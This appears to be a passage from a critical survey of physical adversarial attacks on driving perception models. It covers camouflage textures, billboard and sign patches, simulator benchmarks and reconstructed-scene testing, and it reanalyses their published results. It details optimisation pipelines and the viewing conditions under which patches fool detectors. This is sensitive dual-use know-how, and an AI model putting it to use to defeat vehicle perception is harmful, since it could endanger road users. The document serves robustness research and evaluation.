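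Published comparisons also differ on how well individual camouflages work. In the ACTIVE team's test, a random pattern lowered YOLOv3's AP to 70%, while FCA lowered it only to 77%. In Zhou and colleagues' test, FCA did better than the random pattern (0.56 compared with 0.62). The teams used different views and weather, and each found its own method the most effective.

In their main tests, all four teams scored separate images instead of continuous video, so their results do not show whether rendering errors vary between frames. A UV-mapped texture stays fixed to the bodywork, but the simple projection in DTA depends on the camera's position, so the pattern may slide over the car as the camera moves. The learned lighting could also flicker. These changes might interrupt a tracker or help the detector find the car again, so they could raise or lower the measured success of an attack.

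### Connecting a differentiable renderer to the engine

UNDREAM, by Phute and colleagues, renders the complete image in Unreal Engine 5 and uses Mitsuba, a differentiable ray-tracing renderer, only to compute gradients. Before the attack starts, a script reads the positions of the camera and the object in every frame and recreates the arrangement in Mitsuba. The script also converts the coordinates, because the two programs use different axes and units.

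Each step of the attack then works as follows:

1. Unreal draws the scene with the current texture.
2. The perception model processes the images, and the program calculates how each image pixel affects the loss.
3. Mitsuba converts this into the effect of each texture pixel.
4. The program adjusts the texture and loads it back into Unreal.

In the chain rule, the detector still provides the first factor, and Mitsuba provides the second. The images keep Unreal's shadows, weather and occlusion, and one texture covers the same object throughout a sequence. Only the gradients are approximate. Mitsuba cannot reproduce complex weather, so in fog, for example, it may overestimate how much a texture pixel matters. This error would probably weaken the attack and understate its possible success, but it would not make a failed attack count as a success.

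Phute and colleagues tested UNDREAM on the detector DETR, with limits on how far each colour value could move from its starting point. With a limit of 50 on a scale of 255, mAP fell from 100% to between 40% and 45%, depending on the attack algorithm. Without an effective limit, it fell to between 14% and 16%. (The paper's text gives 6.9%, which is not in its results table.) The score of 100% without an attack suggests that the test scenes were easy for DETR.

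The tests show that the connection works, but not how much it improves on earlier methods. To measure the improvement, Phute and colleagues would also have had to optimise a texture in a separate renderer and compare both textures in Unreal. When the optimiser worked on a sphere, it changed mainly the part of the texture that the camera could see, so a texture for a car needs training views from every direction that matters in the test.

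### CARLA-GeAR

CARLA-GeAR, by Nesti and colleagues, generates labelled datasets for testing perception models and defences against adversarial patches. It puts the patches on roadside billboards or on the back of a truck in front of the camera. The user chooses a task, a town, a scene and, optionally, a patch file. The program then repeatedly clears the other vehicles and pedestrians, places the camera car at a random position within set limits, adds new traffic, and saves the image, the labels and the exact positions of the camera and the billboard.

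The tool covers four tasks, for which Nesti and colleagues tested seven models.

| Task | Models | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation (a class for every pixel) | DDRNet, BiSeNet | Overlap of predicted and true areas |
| Detection in a single image | Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet | mAP |
| Depth from a single camera | GLPDepth, AdaBins | Error in metres |
| Three-dimensional detection from two cameras | Stereo R-CNN | Average precision |

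The datasets in the paper cover ten situations: six single billboards, three pairs of billboards and the truck. Each has 100 patch-free images for optimisation and 50 for validation. It also has 50 test images with a patch made for each model, 50 with a random patch and 50 with none. The test sets share a seed, so their images differ only in the patch. APRICOT, the collection of photographed patches, has no matching clean images and supports only object detection.

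Nesti and colleagues make a patch using simplified images and test it in the full simulator. Their program uses the positions of the camera and the billboard to warp the patch onto the training images, where it optimises the patch. It then loads the finished patch into CARLA, where Unreal renders it with the scene's lighting. Success is therefore measured on rendered images instead of pasted ones, though the tests may still understate how strong an attack that accounts for lighting would be.

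The patches measured 3.7 by 7.4 metres, with one pixel for every 2.5 centimetres. Their area is more than 400 times that of a 10-inch sticker, so the results are weak evidence about small patches on signs. The team chose 100 training images after comparing different training-set sizes, with ten optimisations for each. They also tested five mild weather settings on three billboards that faced the sun differently. Since the weather had little effect on the attacks, they ran the remaining tests at noon under a clear sky.

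They compared four defences. Z-Mask, FPDA and HyperNeuron check for unusually strong activity inside the model, which a patch often causes. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) filters out areas of the image with fine, high-contrast detail. They used the first three to recognise patched images, and Z-Mask and LGS to cover or smooth the patch before it could affect the result.

The measure of recognition was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a defence gives a patched image a higher suspicion score than a clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The three defences did well in most situations, and Z-Mask was the most consistent, but all three did poorly with two of the billboards and the truck. A test in only one of the easier scenes would have missed this weakness. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024), for example, describes tests of a newer defence in a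 single CARLA-GeAR billboard scene, with randomly placed objects for variety.

Masking could also do harm. In five billboard situations and the truck situation, the patches hardly affected DDRNet, and the defences made its output worse than it was without them. A defence that runs constantly on a car would do this harm on every drive, even though patches are presumably rare.

The attacks were not adapted to the defences, so these results probably overstate how well the defences would work against an attacker who knows about them. Zheng and colleagues found that adapted attacks on person detectors can get past most defences.

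The choice of measure made the attacks on object detection look weaker than they were. The mAP hardly changed, although Nesti and colleagues could see the patches' effects in the images. They write that CARLA's labels are often too detailed and may include hidden objects. If the labels include objects the detector would have missed anyway, the score is already low without a patch, so a patch can't lower it as much. The team calls for measures designed for such attacks.

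CARLA's images also look different from the photographs on which developers usually train perception models. To reduce the resulting errors, Nesti and colleagues adjusted three of the models with 100 CARLA images without billboards. The adjusted models work better in the simulator, but they are no longer exactly the ones their developers trained on real photographs.

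## What do controlled tests of weather, distance and viewpoint show?

In a game engine, researchers can change noon to night or raise the camera while keeping everything else the same. ACTIVE, RAUCA and similar camouflage papers mostly used their own test conditions. Three benchmark studies tested several published attacks under a shared, wider range of conditions. The detailed tables in these studies often support a narrower conclusion than the headline figures suggest, and sometimes a different one.

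### One car, seven scenes, three kinds of weather

*Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the DCI (Discrete and Continuous Instant-level) dataset. *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a later, longer account of the same experiments.

The discrete part shows one car model, an Audi E-Tron, at more than 20,000 positions, from 40 angles and 15 distances, in varying light and haze. The continuous part has seven scenes, such as a left turn and the exit from a parking lot, each shown at noon in clear weather, on a clear night and at a wet, cloudy sunset. As in FCA, CARLA draws the street and a differentiable renderer draws the car. Earlier programs of this kind passed only positions from CARLA to the renderer, so the car looked equally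 bright at noon and at midnight. Zhang and colleagues also passed the light's direction, colour and strength.

The tests covered FCA, DAS and a third camouflage, ASA. The table shows the drop in AP, in percentage points, for the discrete part. Without camouflage, AP was 65.4% for YOLOv3, 73.4% for YOLOv6 and 56.8% for Faster R-CNN.

| Camouflage | YOLOv3 | YOLOv6 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
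| ASA | 23.8 | 7.7 | 12.1 |
| FCA | 8.6 | 5.0 | 9.6 |
| DAS | 8.0 | 7.7 | 6.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ASA is about twice as effective as the other two attacks, with an average loss of 14.5 points compared with 7.7 and 7.3. Most of that lead comes from YOLOv3. Against YOLOv6, ASA and DAS did equally well. The losses may overstate the effectiveness of all three attacks, because Jiang and colleagues write that they optimised the textures on the discrete part, which also supplies these scores.

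Both papers also report that results in the same scene were similar in different weather. Their own table contradicts this. Here are YOLOv3's AP scores in three of the scenes, first with normal paint and then with ASA:

| Scene | Clear noon | Clear night | Wet sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer stands still (B) | 99.6 → 50.9 | 98.8 → 56.3 | 98.1 → 55.6 |
| Observer drives straight on (B) | 75.1 → 27.3 | 79.8 → 76.5 | 75.3 → 52.9 |
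| Observer turns left | 42.2 → 55.8 | 79.4 → 71.1 | 22.5 → 25.8 |

The claim holds for ASA in the first scene. In the second, the detector found the normally painted car about equally well in all three conditions, but ASA lowered detection by 48 points at noon and 3 at night. FCA, by contrast, lowered YOLOv3's detection by 8 points at noon and 35 at night in the scene with the stationary observer.

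In the left-turn scene, the camouflages often helped the detector. DAS raised YOLOv3's AP at noon from 42% to 70%. Across the seven scenes, AP was higher with camouflage than with normal paint in 36 of the 189 combinations of scene, weather, detector and camouflage. Perhaps the normal paint blended into some backgrounds and the bright patterns stood out. A random texture would have helped test this, but the dataset has none.

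AP was near 100% in one static scene but about 68% in the other, lower than in either scene where the observer drove straight ahead. The papers' claim that detectors did better in static scenes is therefore true of only one of them. Different attacks produced similar curves in the parking lot, which the papers take as a sign that attack algorithms may be approaching a "limitation". But AP there averaged only 30% with normal paint, so no attack could lower it much. In Suryanto and colleagues' own test, their ACTIVE attack, published the same year, was far more effective than FCA or DAS.

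DCI covers many angles and distances, but its published scores average over them. The scores therefore show how weather changes the result within a scene, but not the separate effect of distance or viewing angle.

### The same 7,200 images for every attack

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) loads finished textures into CARLA, so that Unreal renders the car and the street together. Its main test covers 48 detectors and 20 attacks, eight on vehicles and twelve on people. Each attack has 7,200 images, one for every combination of three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera elevations, eight directions, five distances and three places. Corresponding images for two attacks on the same kind of object differ only in the texture. Further sets show the objects unaltered and, as a control, with a random texture.

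Their main measure is recall, which is 1 minus the false negative rate. From it they calculate

$$\mathrm{ASR}=1-\frac{R_{\text{attack}}}{R_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $R$ is the recall with or without the attack. If recall falls from 98% to 49%, the attack success rate is 50%. It is negative if the texture makes objects easier to find.

ACTIVE was the most effective attack on vehicles overall. Lian and colleagues rank the YOLO models, RTMDet, DDQ and a detector built on EfficientNet among the most robust. The next table gives recall and mAP, in percent, for some of the detectors. Each cell lists results for normal paint, the random texture and ACTIVE.

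| Detector | Recall: normal / random / ACTIVE | mAP: normal / random / ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 97.5 / 97.9 / 96.7 | 88.6 / 76.0 / 74.4 |
| YOLOv7 | 96.2 / 92.4 / 93.1 | 90.6 / 77.4 / 76.2 |
| DDQ | 98.3 / 97.6 / 97.2 | 80.9 / 55.0 / 45.7 |
| DAB-DETR | 98.0 / 90.9 / 92.8 | 83.8 / 39.1 / 19.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 84.6 / 47.9 / 26.8 | 77.2 / 37.5 / 14.1 |
| DETR | 74.6 / 32.8 / 23.2 | 63.6 / 11.4 / 4.8 |

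By the formula above, the random texture alone had a success rate of 43% against Faster R-CNN, compared with 68% for ACTIVE. Five of the eight vehicle attacks hid fewer cars from Faster R-CNN than the random texture did. This is less surprising given that some of those textures came from attacks on aerial images or distance estimates. Still, their effect would have looked substantial if they had been compared only with normal paint.

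The ranking of detectors depends heavily on the measure. Under the ACTIVE attack, DAB-DETR lost only 5 points of recall but 64 points of mAP. The likely reason is that recall, as standard evaluation software computes it, counts a correct box even if its confidence score is very low, while mAP falls when such a box ranks below false alarms. A driving system has to set a confidence threshold, which would remove many of these weak boxes, so mAP is the more cautious guide to a detector's safety. DDQ's reputation for robustness also looks weaker by that measure. Lian and colleagues describe the 50 in mAR50, their recall measure, as a confidence threshold, but in the standard version it refers to the required overlap between boxes.

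Lian and colleagues also repeated part of the ACTIVE team's test without rain, snow, fog, darkness or distant cameras. ACTIVE then cut YOLOv7's average precision from 93% to 41%, while a random texture cut it only to 85%. In the full set of conditions, the two textures differed by about 1 point. Lian and colleagues take this as evidence that earlier tests were too easy and overstated the attacks. The difference for YOLOv7 is large, but it doesn't show which of the removed conditions mattered. Harder conditions also do not always weaken an attack. In the same study, ACTIVE lowered the average precision of another detector, PVT, by 38 points in the easier conditions and by 47 in the full set.

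Smaller tests, with 100 images each, varied one condition at a time. When only the camera's elevation changed, ACTIVE cut YOLOv5's recall from 100% to 74%, while a random texture had no effect. In the full benchmark, ACTIVE lowered YOLOv5's score by less than 1 point. An attack can therefore work quite well from some views even when its average effect over thousands of views is small. The smaller test does not show how common such views are on a real road.

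Attacks on people did badly. Lian and colleagues list the median success rate across the 48 detectors for ten of these attacks, and the highest is 7%. They attribute this to most of the attacks using a flat patch optimised for a view from the front. Some evidence supports this. A patch with the AdvTexture pattern lowered one detector's score from 87% to 81%, and covering the person's whole surface with the pattern lowered it to 74%. The random texture left it at 87%.

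The benchmark also included three older sign attacks to show that it could handle other objects. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers lowered recall by 1 to 7 points, depending on the detector. Chen and colleagues' pattern, designed against Faster R-CNN, lowered that detector's recall from 89% to 86%, whereas in the parking lot, printed versions of the pattern were almost never detected as stop signs. Weather alone cannot explain such a large gap. If recall includes weak detections, a sign that the detector labels "person" with high confidence and "stop sign" with low confidence still counts as found. The two tests also used different detectors, even where the detectors had the same name.

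### Sampling 100 settings out of 5,400

Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical if each one needs its own optimised texture. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that builds on UNDREAM, had 5,400 possible settings from 10 objects, 9 kinds of weather, 5 camera paths, 4 attack algorithms and 3 detectors. It tested 100 of them, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling.

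The idea is easiest to see with two conditions. Three kinds of weather and three camera paths make nine combinations. A Latin hypercube sample takes three of them, so that every row and every column contains exactly one test:

| | Fixed camera | Orbit | Flyover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | test | | |
| Rain | | | test |
| Fog | | test | |

Three tests picked purely at random might all have been in the rain. With more conditions, the method still spreads the tests across the options for every condition at once, and when there are more tests than options, it repeats each option about equally often. In ALLUDE, each object came up 10 times and each camera path 20 times. But if the attack fails in the grid's rain test, it is unclear whether the rain, the flyover or the combination caused it. A larger sample can separate the average effect of rain from that of the flyover, but 100 tests are too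 few to study combinations.

The program optimised a new texture for each setting and then measured mAP. The detector missed the object in 14 settings even without an attack, which left 86. The attack counted as successful if mAP fell below 0.5, which happened in 40 of the 86 settings (46.5%). mAP fell by at least 0.1 in 62 settings.

| Object | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Traffic light | 8 of 8 |
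| Bus | 8 of 10 |
| Bicycle | 5 of 8 |
| Motorcycle | 5 of 8 |
| Bench | 2 of 4 |
| Car | 4 of 8 |
| Parking meter | 4 of 10 |
| Stop sign | 3 of 10 |
| Pedestrian | 1 of 10 |
| Fire hydrant | 0 of 10 |

With so few trials, the 95% interval is about 11% to 60% for stop signs and 22% to 78% for cars. The data show a difference between traffic lights and fire hydrants, but they do not show that stop signs are harder to attack than cars.

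To compare the conditions, Phute and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a model that predicts the probability of success from the object, weather, camera path, algorithm and detector. They measured its fit by

$$R^2_{\mathrm{McF}}=1-\frac{\ln L}{\ln L_0}$$

where $L$ is the probability that the model assigns to the observed successes and failures, and $L_0$ is the probability under a model that knows only the overall success rate. They then removed one condition at a time. Without the object, the fit dropped by 22 percentage points, and without the camera path by 10. Weather accounted for 4, the attack algorithm for 2 and the detector for less than 1. Only the first two effects were statistically significant.

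These percentages measure how much the model's fit drops when a condition is removed, not shares of the successful attacks. Comparing them directly is a little misleading, because removing a condition lowers the fit even if the condition has no effect, and lowers it more if the condition has many options. The drop expected by chance alone is roughly 8 points for ten objects and 3 for five camera paths. The model also had 26 predictors for only 86 results. Phute and colleagues constrained it by penalizing large effects, which makes the usual significance test approximate. Despite these problems, the object probably does affect the outcome, since success rates range from 0% to 100% across objects.

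The effect of the object itself is less clear because each object appeared in only one scene. The stop sign, for example, was tested only at a rural junction, so its result can't be separated from that setting. The program could also change different surfaces on different objects, such as the face of the stop sign and the pedestrian's clothes. Phute and colleagues suggest that detectors recognise people and hydrants by their outline, which paint cannot alter, whereas buses, traffic lights and stop signs offer a large surface for a texture. This explanation is plausible for the bus but does not fit the stop sign, which had the third-lowest success rate.

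The success rates by camera path were 78% for a fixed elevated camera, 65% for a close orbit at 5 to 10 metres, 45% for a wide orbit at 20 to 30 metres, 41% for a fixed camera in front and 20% for a flyover. The fixed frontal camera had a lower rate than both orbits, which doesn't support Phute and colleagues' statement that attacks are easiest from a fixed position. The 78% is also uncertain because, given 20 tests per path, the published rates and totals are consistent only if it represents 7 successes in 9 settings. The detector would then have missed the unaltered object in the other 11. The two orbits come closest to testing the effect of distance. The attack succeeded more often in the close orbit, but the difference between 13 and 9 successes out of 20 could be chance.

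The findings on weather and detectors need the most care. Phute and colleagues optimised each texture in the same weather in which they then scored it. An attacker who paints a car cannot do this, because the pattern stays the same when the weather changes. The result suggests that an optimiser can find an effective texture for each of many kinds of weather, but it doesn't show whether one texture works in all of them. The attack succeeded in 56% of settings against Faster R-CNN, 48% against DETR and 38% against YOLOv11. With fewer than 30 settings per detector, the difference between Faster R-CNN and YOLOv11 could be anywhere from about −7 to +43 percentage points. The paper's heading "Attack success generalizes across optimizers and detectors" is therefore too strong.

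The sample of 100 settings also lacks a random-texture control, so it cannot show how many of the 40 successes needed an optimised pattern.

### One texture in thirteen conditions

A second ALLUDE experiment comes closer to the attacker's situation and includes the missing control. Phute and colleagues tested six textures on the Audi E-Tron, unchanged throughout: normal paint, random noise, CAMOU, FCA, RAUCA and a new texture of their own. They had optimised the new texture against the detector used in the test, DETR, at noon and from the fixed elevated camera, while the three published textures came from attacks on other detectors. They varied the weather with that camera, then varied the camera path at noon. With normal paint, mAP was 0.89 in the flyover, 0.94 in the close orbit and 1.00 in every other condition. The table shows mAP with the other five textures for 8 of the 13 conditions.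 A low value means the texture hid the car.

| Texture | Noon | Light rain | Heavy rain | Night | Heavy fog | Flyover | Close orbit | Wide orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
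| ALLUDE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

RAUCA and the ALLUDE texture hid the car completely in all nine weather conditions, which Phute and colleagues call "weather-invariant suppression". But random noise also hid it at night, in heavy rain and in heavy fog, and almost did so at dusk and in medium rain, so results from these five conditions can't be used to distinguish an optimised texture from noise. The evidence for optimisation comes from noon, light rain, light fog and medium fog, where RAUCA and the ALLUDE texture clearly beat the noise. FCA clearly beat it only in fog. CAMOU did slightly better than noise in light rain and much worse in heavy fog.

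The scores of exactly 0 and 1 occur because a fixed camera filmed a parked car. The 48 frames of each clip are nearly identical, so the detector tends to find the car in all of them or in none, and each weather result is closer to one observation than to 48 independent ones.

RAUCA and the ALLUDE texture weakened under moving cameras. CAMOU and FCA, which had already failed from the fixed elevated camera at noon, did slightly better on the moving paths at the same hour, although Phute and colleagues report that every texture weakened. In the flyover, the car was easier to detect with CAMOU, FCA or the ALLUDE texture than with random noise. Only RAUCA did better than noise on all three moving paths, and the detector still found the car in many frames.

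The ALLUDE texture likely failed because it was optimised for a view of the car from only one position. A texture optimised over a whole orbit might do better. In the sample of 100 settings, the optimiser worked along each path and succeeded in 65% of close orbits, though the objects and the measure of success were different.

### Comparing the three benchmarks

People were hard to hide from detectors in both PADetBench and ALLUDE. Newer YOLO models also tended to be more robust. YOLOv6's performance fell least in DCI, the YOLO models were among the most robust in PADetBench, and YOLOv11 had the lowest attack success rate in ALLUDE, although that difference could be due to chance. One reason may be that the camouflages in DCI and PADetBench came from attacks on older detectors. ALLUDE is a fairer test because its attacker optimised directly against YOLOv11, but it also has the smallest sample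 of the three.

The studies' weather results are more consistent than their summaries suggest. All three include cases where weather greatly changed the outcome for a fixed texture. For example, ASA lost its effect at night, and random noise hid a car in the rain. The finding that weather hardly matters comes from tests that optimised a new texture for each condition, or from DCI's interpretation of its own table.

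The effect sizes cannot be compared because each study scores them differently. Suppose a detector's mAP falls from 0.98 to 0.55. DCI would report a loss of 43 points. A relative measure like PADetBench's, if applied to mAP instead of recall, would give a success rate of 44%. ALLUDE would count the attack as a failure because 0.55 is above its limit of 0.5.

The stop-sign results from PADetBench, ALLUDE and REAP can hardly be combined, because the tests differ in pattern size, detector, views and definition of success. In PADetBench, the old sticker patterns lowered detectors' recall by at most 7 points. ALLUDE's attack, which could repaint the whole face of the sign and adapt to each condition, succeeded 3 times in 10. In REAP, a 10-inch patch caused detectors to miss or misclassify between 2% and 28% of octagonal signs, depending on the detector. No one has yet run the same stop-sign pattern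 through all three tests.

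## Can an attack be tested inside a reconstruction of a real street?

Researchers can reconstruct a real place by photographing it from many positions and computing a three-dimensional scene from the photographs. A virtual camera can then move freely through the scene, as it can through CARLA's invented streets, whereas REAP's photographs show each real sign from only one position. In AdvScene, a May 2026 preprint, Yuan and Zhang put patches into reconstructed scenes and compared the resulting images with photographs of printed copies of the patches.

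### From photographs to a scene

A program first finds points that appear in several photographs, such as the corner of a window, and uses them to calculate where the camera was for each one. It then fits a model of the scene that reproduces each photograph from the position where it was taken. If the fit is good, the model also gives a correct picture from positions in between.

In a neural radiance field (NeRF), the model is a neural network. Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF*, trained one network per scene. Its input is a point in space and a viewing direction. Its output is the density at that point, meaning how strongly the matter there blocks light, and the colour that it shows in that direction. To draw a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera into the scene, queries the network at many points along it and blends the colours from front to back:

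$$C=\sum_{i} c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j),\qquad \alpha_i=1-e^{-\sigma_i\delta_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour at the $i$-th point, $\sigma_i$ is the density, $\delta_i$ is the distance to the next point, and $\alpha_i$ is the resulting opacity, from 0 to 1. The product is the share of light from the $i$-th point that gets past everything in front of it. Suppose a ray meets a leaf with brightness 0.9 and opacity 0.6, then a leaf with brightness 0.4 and opacity 0.5, then an opaque wall with brightness 0.2. The front leaf contributes 0.54, the leaf behind it 0.08 and the wall 0.04, so the pixel's brightness is 0.66.

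3D Gaussian splatting uses the same blending rule but replaces the network with a list of soft, coloured blobs. The shape of a blob with centre $\mu$ is

$$g(x)=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\,(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\right)$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ sets how far the blob extends in each direction. The value is 1 at the centre and about 0.61 one standard deviation away. The renderer flattens each blob onto the image, sorts the blobs by distance and blends them, with $\alpha_i$ equal to the blob's own opacity times its value at that pixel. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023) reports at least 30 frames per second at a resolution of 1080p. The list also makes editing easier, because a program can pick out the blobs that form the face of a sign and recolour them.

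Researchers first used these methods to create attacks. In *Adv3D* (2023), for example, the adversarial object is a NeRF optimised to make detectors less confident about the objects around it. AdvScene instead takes a finished, flat patch and measures where it works.

### Why one attacked picture is not enough

AdvScene works out the shape of the clean scene from many photographs, but it has only one image of the patch, the anchor view, into which an attack program has drawn the pattern. Yuan and Zhang chose to use a single image because photographing patches from all sides would require printing every patch they wanted to test.

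A single picture shows the colour along each ray but not the distance to the coloured surface. Suppose a patch 30 centimetres wide hangs on a stop sign 76 centimetres wide, 5 metres from the camera. A patch 24 centimetres wide, floating 4 metres from the camera, would fill the same pixels. But if the camera moves 2 metres sideways, the floating patch appears half a metre from the centre of the sign, so nearly all of it is past the sign's edge.

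Colour creates another ambiguity, which Zhang, Riegler and colleagues (2020) call the shape-radiance ambiguity in *NeRF++*. A model with the wrong shape can still match its photographs if its colours change with the viewing direction in a way that hides the mistake. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) uses this directional colour to make blobs that show an adversarial texture only from certain directions. A patch that looks right in the anchor view can therefore look quite different from the side.

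### How AdvScene attaches the patch

Yuan and Zhang first reconstruct the clean scene with Gaussian splatting. They choose an anchor view, optimise a patch for it with an existing method that includes EOT, and keep the attacked image and a mask of the patch. The patch covers 20% of the object by default, and its design stays fixed after this step.

The program then transfers the patch into the scene with two sets of blobs. It changes the colour and opacity of the blobs that already form the surface under the patch, but keeps their positions fixed. These blobs may be too few or too large to show the fine detail of an adversarial pattern, so the program adds many new ones. To place them, it collects the nearest depth values inside the mask, fits a plane through them and puts each new blob where a camera ray meets that plane. Precise placement matters for traffic signs because they are thin,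 and a small error in depth could put part of the patch behind the sign.

Next, the program adjusts the blobs until the render matches the attacked picture. The main loss is the average colour error inside the mask:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}=\frac{\sum_p M(p)\,\lVert I(p)-I^{\star}(p)\rVert_1}{\sum_p M(p)}$$

where $p$ is a pixel, $M$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, $I$ is the current render and $I^{\star}$ is the attacked picture. A similar term measures unwanted changes outside the patch in the anchor view. Two more terms use other views, for which no attacked picture exists. They rise when colours change outside the area where the patch should appear, or when stray blobs float there. The last term keeps the new blobs on the surface:

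$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{normal}}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{g\in N}\left(\frac{\min(|\Delta_g|,\tau)}{\tau}\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the set of new blobs, $\Delta_g$ is how far blob $g$ has moved in front of or behind its starting point, and $\tau$ is a chosen distance. If $\tau$ is 1 centimetre, a blob that has moved half a centimetre contributes 0.25, and one that has moved 1 centimetre or more contributes 1. A fixed limit also restricts how far blobs can drift.

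To see what each part contributes, Yuan and Zhang switched them off one at a time. Lower values in the table are better.

| Version | Colour error in the patch | Depth error in other views |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.127 | 0.124 |
| New blobs not optimised | 0.333 | 0.046 |
| Reused blobs not optimised | 0.180 | 0.140 |
| No protection of the anchor view outside the patch | 0.128 | 0.140 |
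| No terms for other views | 0.128 | 0.127 |
| No surface attachment | 0.115 | 0.135 |

The new blobs are needed to reproduce the pattern, but they more than double the depth error. The terms for other views make almost no difference to either number. Oddly, removing the term that protects the rest of the anchor view reduced the colour error there from 0.028 to 0.001, even though the term is meant to reduce that error. The test covers only colour and depth, so it doesn't show which parts affect whether the attack succeeds.

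### The operational envelope

With the patch in place, the renderer can show it from any position. Yuan and Zhang define the operational envelope as the set of viewing conditions in which the fixed patch works:

$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta\in\Theta \mid S(\theta)=1\}$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of all conditions under study, $\theta$ is one of them, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Each condition consists of nine numbers. Three describe how the camera is turned, three its position relative to the object (horizontal angle, height angle and distance), and three its zoom and the horizontal and vertical shift of the image.

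An envelope contains more information than a success rate. A patch might work between 5 and 12 metres, for instance, and at up to 20 degrees on one side of the sign but only 10 degrees on the other. Its success rate depends on which views the researchers sample. If they test it only between 5 and 12 metres and within 10 degrees, they will report 100%. Including views from 30 metres would lower that figure. For a road test, it is more useful to know how much of a car's approach falls inside the envelope.

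### Do the renders match the printed patches?

Yuan and Zhang tested AdvScene on seven real objects, using about 305 images of each. The objects were three traffic signs (stop, slow and speed limit), a binder, a laptop, a book and an envelope. For each object, they optimised a patch to make an image classifier output a chosen wrong class. They added the patch to the reconstruction, attached a printed copy to the real object and photographed it from many positions. They then estimated the camera's position for each photograph and rendered the scene from there. For comparison, they transformed the flat patch for each view and pasted it onto a render without the patch.

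Over all views, the printed patches succeeded in 45.26% of cases, the AdvScene renders in 45.96% and the flat overlays in 51.72%. AdvScene's rate is within one percentage point of the printed patches' rate, and the overlays' error of about 6.5 points also looks modest. The agreement is weaker when distances and angles are examined separately.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | AdvScene | Flat overlay |
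|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |

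In close views from 45 degrees or more, the printed patches almost never worked, while the overlays succeeded 60% of the time. AdvScene's results for these views agreed with those of the printed patches. Averaged equally across all eight rows, AdvScene's error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 19 for the overlay.

Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene's success rates were about 1.7 times those of the printed patches. The overlay's rates were too low at that range, but closer to the printed patches' rates than AdvScene's were. Yuan and Zhang suggest that errors in the reconstruction and in the estimated camera position matter more when the object covers fewer pixels. These rows in the table matter most for driving, because a car has to recognise a sign from much farther away than 3 metres.

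According to Yuan and Zhang, the overlay fails at steep angles because it keeps the patch's frontal appearance, which a real patch loses when the camera sees it from the side. But from 1 to 3 metres away, the printed patches worked better at steep angles than from the front, so a steep angle alone can't explain the near-zero rate in close views. The rows may contain different mixtures of the seven objects, some with stronger patches than others.

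The failure of the overlay is also weak evidence against REAP, because REAP fits the patch to the corners of the sign, so the patch narrows as the sign turns away. A fairer baseline for AdvScene would be a flat rectangle carrying the patch, placed on the plane that the program has already fitted to the surface and drawn in exact perspective. This baseline would need no new blobs, so the comparison would show how much the blobs improve the result.

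The reported agreement between AdvScene and the photographs compares only success rates, which can be equal even if the attack succeeds in different views. Suppose a printed patch succeeds in views 1 to 45 out of 100 and the rendered patch in views 56 to 100. By the paper's measure, 1 minus the difference between the two rates, the agreement is 100%, although the outcomes match in only 10 views. The matched pairs could have been used to count identical outcomes, which is a stricter test. The number of photographs also makes the evidence look larger than it is, since they show only seven patches on seven objects.

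### Fifty-nine object scenes and 28 street scenes

For the large test, Yuan and Zhang used 28 Waymo scenes with traffic signs and 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of photographs of objects such as books, benches and suitcases, taken from many angles. They varied the nine viewing conditions one at a time, using 91 values for each condition and three versions of each value with different noise. This gives 2,457 views per scene, or more than 200,000 in total.

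On CO3D, patches designed to produce a chosen wrong class worked best near the anchor view and quickly lost their effect as the camera moved away. Patches designed only to hide the correct class, or to make a detector miss the object, worked over a wider range of views. Rotating the camera around its line of sight had little effect, because the patch keeps its shape and size in the image. Zooming in helped the attack up to a point. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed from far away and at steep angles, and round patches were about as effective as square ones.

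The range of transformations used in EOT also affected the envelope. Patches optimised with rotations of up to 5 degrees and small changes in scale and light did little better than patches made without EOT. Rotations of up to 20 degrees, with larger changes in scale and light, widened the envelope considerably. Increasing the rotations to 30 degrees brought no consistent further gain.

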